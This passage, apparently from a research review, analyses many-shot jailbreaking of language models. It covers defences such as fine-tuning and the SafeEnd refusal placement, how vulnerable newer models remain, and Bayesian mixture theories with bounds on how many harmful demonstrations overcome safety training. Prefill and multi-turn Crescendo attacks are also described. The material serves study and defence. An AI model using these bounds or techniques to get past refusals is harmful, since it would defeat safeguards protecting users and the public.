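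The training did little damage elsewhere. To test in-context learning, Ackerman and Panickssery gave the model strings of ones and zeros paired with strings of "odds" and "evens", without instructions, and the fine-tuned model did as well as the original. It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Its overall MT-Bench score of 7.73 was not significantly different from the original's 7.85. It did clearly worse only in long, friendly conversations, where the judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to a change of style and expect more varied training conversations to reduce it.

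Ackerman and Panickssery saw the slope flatten, while Anil's team did not. They credit their training on attacks with invented labels, and report that without these the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. The length of the training attacks could matter just as much. Anil's team trained on at most ten demonstrations and tested on about three times as many, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful demonstrations and tested on 48. Their flat slope may therefore hold only over lengths covered in training. They acknowledge that the NLL could start to fall again in longer prompts, but note that the earlier study found no change of slope as the attacks grew to hundreds of demonstrations.

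The model's size is another limitation. Removing the official markers stopped almost all the attacks on the three harmful sets, even without fine-tuning, and Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this was partly because a model with 8 billion parameters couldn't make sense of the invented labels. A larger model probably could. On Claude 2.0, changing the labels had shifted the intercept but not the exponent.

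Training against harmful demonstrations may also leave a model vulnerable to other attacks. Kim and colleagues, who note that Meta reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks, compared the 8-billion-parameter version before and after instruction tuning (the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant). After tuning, harmful demonstrations were less effective as attacks, while harmless ones were more effective. The malicious role instruction makes this comparison harder to interpret, as it does the others, but the result is a reason to test trained models on more than the attack they were trained to resist.

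### Newer models

Models released after Claude 2.0 remained vulnerable to the attack. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a safety report published with the models, Anthropic used an evaluation drawn from the many-shot study. Opus 4 acted on requests for harmful advice about 25% of the time, almost exactly the rate for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 3. Vulnerability had stayed about the same across these generations, although the results on model size might have suggested it would grow. Anthropic called the vulnerability concerning and added that its protections against the most serious misuse do not depend on how well the model resists this attack, because they include safeguards separate from the model's own behaviour.

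The June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 covers a related attack, prefill, in which someone writes the opening of the model's reply so that the model appears to have complied already, then lets it continue. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 more robust to misuse in general than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more susceptible to prefill.

FAR.AI, a research organisation independent of the model developers, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models in 2026 for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this cost differed more than a hundredfold between models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. These figures cover all kinds of jailbreaks, so they don't isolate the effect of demonstrations.

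OpenAI's recent models look strongest against demonstrations specifically. GPT-OSS-20B hardly responded to 128 of them, and *Involuntary In-Context Learning* found that the plain format had a 0% success rate on GPT-5.4. Dai and Patel guess that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B against many-shot attacks, which would fit Ackerman and Panickssery's success with such training on a smaller model. Gemma-4-31B, also a 2026 model, remained highly susceptible.

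## Theories of why demonstrations change refusal

Most explanations of these results assume that safety training makes harmful behaviour rare but does not remove it. On this view, a trained model is a blend of a harmful and a safe way of responding, and demonstrations are evidence about which one fits the conversation.

### The mixture theorem

In their 2024 revision, Wei and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. They write the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture,

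P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S,

where P_H produces harmful responses and P_S produces safe ones. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the harmful part before the model has read a prompt. Safety training lowers λ, but Wei and colleagues assume that it never reaches zero, partly because the training text contains toxic material.

They make three assumptions:

- Both parts give any request the same probability, so only the responses carry evidence about which part is at work.
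- Within each part, the response depends on the current request alone and not on earlier dialogues.
- The two parts are distinguishable. The harmful part's most likely response to a harmful request is more than e^Δ times as probable under the harmful part as under the safe part, for some fixed Δ above zero. The same holds in reverse for the safe part's most likely response.

The proof uses Bayes' rule, by which the odds after reading some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much better one hypothesis explains the evidence than the other. The requests cancel out because of the first assumption. The second assumption lets the rest split into one factor per demonstration, and the third makes each factor larger than e^Δ. After k harmful demonstrations, the odds of the harmful part against the safe part are therefore at least

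(λ / (1 − λ)) · e^(kΔ).

The exponential term eventually outweighs any starting odds, however small λ is. Wei and colleagues then define risk as the expected harmfulness of a response, on a scale from 0 to 1. They show that the model's risk falls short of the harmful part's own risk by at most (2/λ)e^(−kΔ). To bring this gap down to a chosen tolerance ε, it is enough to have

k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

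harmful demonstrations. For refusals, the matching bound has 1 − λ in place of λ:

k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)).

Wei and colleagues credit two earlier papers for their approach. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) studied models whose pre-training text is a mixture of hidden tasks. They proved that examples in the prompt let such a model identify the right task, because each wrong task becomes exponentially less likely to produce the prompt, relative to the right one, as examples are added. Their result holds even if the labels in the examples are random, since the inputs alone can identify the task. Under Wei and colleagues' first assumption, the inputs can't do this for refusal, so all the evidence has to come from the responses.

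Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied the mixture idea to safety training. Their bound has almost the same form, with ln 4 in place of ln 2, but it applies to the number of sentences in an adversarial prompt instead of the number of demonstrations. To estimate the quantities in the bound, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-13B-Chat to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for the harmful part of the model, which nobody knows how to extract. The estimates implied that about three sentences of disagreeable text would make the original chat model disagreeable, which was close to the result when they tested it.

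Wolf and colleagues also found that their counterpart of Δ was about five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before safety training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, so each piece of evidence for it has a larger effect.

### A worked example

If λ = 0.001, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound for the attack is 0.69 + 6.91 + 2.30 = 9.90, so ten harmful demonstrations are enough. For refusals, the middle term is almost zero and the total is just under 3, so three refusal demonstrations are enough.

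Wei and colleagues see this difference as matching their experiments, in which one or two refusals helped while the attack needed more demonstrations. However, the experiments tested refusals against jailbreaks, and the bound for refusals covers only refusals followed by a plain harmful request. In the example, the harmful part starts with a weight of 0.1%, so the model is already within the tolerance without any refusals.

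The attack half is more informative. If each demonstration shifts the log-odds by exactly Δ, the weight of the harmful part grows as follows.

| Harmful demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the harmful part | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 13% | 52% | 96% |

Each demonstration adds the same amount of evidence, but the first few seem to have little effect on refusal, and nearly all of the change seems to come with the next few. GPT-4 showed this threshold, with an attack success rate of 1% at five demonstrations and 46% at ten.

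The resemblance is only partial. In log-odds, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 rose by about 0.9 per demonstration between five and ten demonstrations, by 0.3 between ten and fifteen, and by almost nothing between fifteen and twenty. The gains would have been equal if Δ were constant and the harmful part always complied. Either later demonstrations carry less evidence, or the harmful part does not comply with some requests, which would cap the success rate.

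### Where the mixture model fits and where it fails

Wei and colleagues did not test their assumptions separately, but several consequences can be compared with other groups' experiments. In their model, if safety training cuts λ a thousandfold, from 0.001 to 0.000001, an attacker needs ln(1000)/Δ more demonstrations, or about seven when Δ is 1. As long as λ is above zero, the attack still works with enough demonstrations. This agrees with the finding of Anil's team that safety training raised the intercept of the power law but left the exponent roughly unchanged.

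The model also implies that refusals placed before an attack subtract a fixed amount from the log-odds, so the attacker can offset them with more demonstrations. Wolf and colleagues prove something similar for a protective text at the top of the prompt: the length of adversarial text sufficient to overcome it grows in proportion to the length of the protective text. In Wei and colleagues' test on Vicuna, two refusals cut the attack's success rate from 8% to 1% with one harmful demonstration, from 45% to 36% with five, and from 87% to 56% with ten. More demonstrations did overcome the refusals, but the drops in log-odds were about 2.2, 0.4 and 1.7, which is far from constant, even allowing for the noise in a rate as low as 1%.

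The theory fails more clearly to explain the effect of order. Reordering the factors of a product doesn't change it, so moving the harmful demonstrations around should have no effect, but Dai and Patel found a clear one. The second assumption is probably the cause of this failure, since real models' responses depend heavily on recent text.

The effect of harmless demonstrations is also hard for this theory to explain. If the model's harmful and safe parts would answer a request for a soup recipe in the same way, a dialogue about soup should leave the odds between them unchanged. But Dai and Patel found that harmless dialogues made Gemma and Llama less likely to comply with harmful requests.

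While the harmful part's weight in the model is small, each demonstration lowers the negative log-likelihood of a harmful response by about Δ, so the curve starts as a straight line. Once the harmful part dominates, the curve approaches its floor exponentially. The model therefore does not produce a power law, which would fall quickly at first and then ever more slowly over hundreds of demonstrations.

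### Later Bayesian accounts

The power-law objection may be weaker than it looks. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve from a mixture much like the one above and compared it with the power law on real models. For two competing behaviours, the probability of the next demonstrated response after n demonstrations is

(ρ₁p₁^(cn+1) + ρ₂p₂^(cn+1)) / (ρ₁p₁^(cn) + ρ₂p₂^(cn)).

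Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the starting weights of the demonstrated behaviour and its alternative, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of a typical demonstration under each. The number c adjusts how much evidence one demonstration provides.

The average error across seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) was 0.163 for this formula, 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve with no Bayesian motivation. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. However, Arora and colleagues measured the error in raw probabilities rather than negative log-likelihood, so the comparison barely measures how well each formula predicts very unlikely responses.

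Arora and colleagues also studied how training affects suppressed behaviour. They trained small models on artificial text from five random processes, then fine-tuned them on text from only one. Light fine-tuning greatly changed the starting weights but hardly affected what the models had learned about the other four processes. Heavier fine-tuning reduced that knowledge too, as did direct preference optimization. So training can, in principle, reduce a model's knowledge of a suppressed behaviour as well as lower λ.

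Arora and colleagues fitted their Bayesian formula to Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned version had lower starting weights for unsafe behaviour, but with enough demonstrations, the weight of that behaviour still approached its maximum in both versions. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners, since other formulas fit just as well.

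Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, kept the Bayesian framework but let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of demonstrations, N:

log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour = b + γN^(1−d).

The constant b is the starting log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and d is a discount that, when above zero, makes each demonstration add less than the one before. If d is zero, every demonstration counts equally, as in the worked example.

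Safety training delays an attack much longer if a discount gives the demonstrations diminishing returns. Suppose λ = 0.001 and γ = 1. The two behaviours become equally likely after about 7 demonstrations without a discount, and after about 48 with d = 0.5. If training lowers λ to one in a million, the numbers rise to about 14 and 191. Lowering this starting weight still can't stop an attacker who keeps adding demonstrations.

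The formula also covers activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change to b, so it should move the threshold without changing the shape of the curve. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 128 demonstrations of answers to yes/no personality questions, including the psychopathy questions that Anil's team had used. The correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for the number of demonstrations at the crossover.

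The fit is close, but for the main result the researchers tested the formula on held-out steering strengths, not held-out prompt lengths, so the result doesn't show that measurements on short prompts can predict what happens in long ones. They also chose the discount to match the power laws that others had observed. The formula therefore makes Bayesian updating consistent with those curves but doesn't explain why later demonstrations count for less.

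Dai and Patel designed their mixed prompts to apply this account to safety. Their results suggest that in most models the demonstrations are evidence of whether this assistant answers harmful requests, rather than of a general tendency to comply.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, September 2026) applies the λ mixture from Wei and colleagues to models that accept images as well as text, and builds harmless demonstrations into the theory. Each harmful demonstration adds to the log-odds of the harmful part of the mixture, and each harmless one subtracts from them. A further term subtracts from them for each pair of similar harmful demonstrations, because near-copies provide little new evidence. This would explain why Anil's attack failed when every demonstration was about discrimination.

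The penalty for similar pairs grows too quickly in long prompts, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of demonstrations. If each demonstration adds 1 and each pair subtracts 0.02, the total peaks at around 50 demonstrations and then falls, whereas Anil's attack kept improving well beyond that. To match this result, the penalty per pair would have to shrink as the prompt grows. The formula also still ignores the order of the demonstrations.

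Zhang and colleagues looked for the two parts inside Qwen3-VL-8B. They collected the model's internal activations under different sets of demonstrations and fitted one to four clusters to them. Two clusters gave the best balance between accuracy and simplicity. But the researchers had varied the prompts, so the clusters may partly reflect two kinds of prompt rather than two modes of the model.

### Demonstrations as temporary fine-tuning

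Chen, Zhang and colleagues offered a different explanation in May 2026. They proposed that putting harmful demonstrations in the prompt has nearly the same effect as fine-tuning the model on them, except that the effect ends when the prompt is removed.

Their direct evidence comes from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They found the directions that best captured the variation among ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, then tracked where a fixed harmful request fell as they put 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful demonstrations before it. With one demonstration, the request lay among the harmful prompts. It moved steadily as they added more, and with 16 it lay among the harmless prompts. The models' internal state therefore changes gradually, even where refusals appear to collapse suddenly. The measurements stop at 16 demonstrations, while the attacks in the same paper use 32 to 256.

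The link to fine-tuning is theoretical. Fine-tuning changes the weights by taking small steps that make the training responses more likely. Chen and colleagues draw on earlier work that describes how a transformer processes its context as a series of small, temporary weight changes. They then use a first-order approximation, which keeps only the part of the effect proportional to the size of the step:

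change in activations ≈ −(η/N) × (sum of the effects of the N demonstrations),

where η is the step size. The approximation holds only for small steps, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out details of the architecture and of how models generate text. There is also a problem with the formula as written. Dividing by N turns the sum into an average, so sixteen similar demonstrations would move the activations no further than one, unless η grows with N.

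A gradual drift doesn't settle which theory is right, because Bayesian updating could also produce a drift by putting growing weight on the harmful part. A more decisive test would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on the same demonstrations and check whether its activations move in the same direction. The drift measurements don't include that comparison. The two theories may also be compatible, since Bayesian updating could describe the behaviour that temporary weight changes produce.

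### One refusal after the request

Chen and colleagues used their theory to design SafeEnd, a defence that adds one fixed example of a refusal after the user's request, not before it as in ICD. The table shows the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B for each position of that refusal. Crescendo is an attack that escalates over several turns of conversation.

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench |
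|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 69.0% | 71.5% |
| Middle | 42.5% | 51.2% | 55.8% |
| After the request | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

The position of the refusals mattered far more than their number. The team's version of in-context defense (ICD) used ten refusals and still left the many-shot attack success rate on HarmBench at 55.0%, only three percentage points below the rate with a single refusal at the start. Wei and colleagues had already suggested placing refusals after an attacker's demonstrations but did not test it.

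The result counts equally against the mixture theorem, in which order is irrelevant, and the first-order formula, which adds up the effects of the demonstrations and gives the same total in any order. Chen and colleagues argue that a refusal has an unusually strong effect because safety training has concentrated refusals in a small region of the activations. That might explain why one refusal can outweigh many harmful demonstrations, but not why the same refusal has so little effect at the start.

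It is also unclear how the model still answers a harmless request when a refusal is added after it. In Llama and similar models, each token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so the added refusal can affect what the model writes next but not how it represents the request. If the prompt ends with the assistant declining a different question, the model might treat the conversation as finished or continue the refusal. A safety judge would count either outcome as a successful defence.

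The tests on harmless requests suggest this isn't the usual outcome. With SafeEnd, Llama's score on GSM8K fell only from 78.1 to 77.8. On OKTest, a set of harmless everyday questions, unnecessary refusals rose from 8.0% to 8.4% for Llama and from 1.6% to 3.2% for Qwen. The model must therefore return to the original request in most cases, but Chen and colleagues print only the example refusal, not the assembled prompt, so the mechanism remains unexplained.

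SafeEnd also worked on models whose weights the team could not access. With 32 harmful demonstrations on HarmBench, it lowered the attack success rate from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against Crescendo and another multi-turn attack, the rate was 0.0% on all four models in the main test. However, the team did not test SafeEnd with an attack optimised against its fixed refusal, and ICD had lost much of its apparent strength under that kind of test.

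The undefended rates also need clarification. The main results give 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen with 32 demonstrations. But in the description of a test with 32 to 256 demonstrations, Llama reaches 63.5% only at 64, and Qwen rises from 22.0% at 32 to 39.5% with more. SafeEnd kept both models at about 4% or below throughout, so the reduction is large either way. For Qwen at 32 demonstrations, it could be 36 percentage points or about 18.
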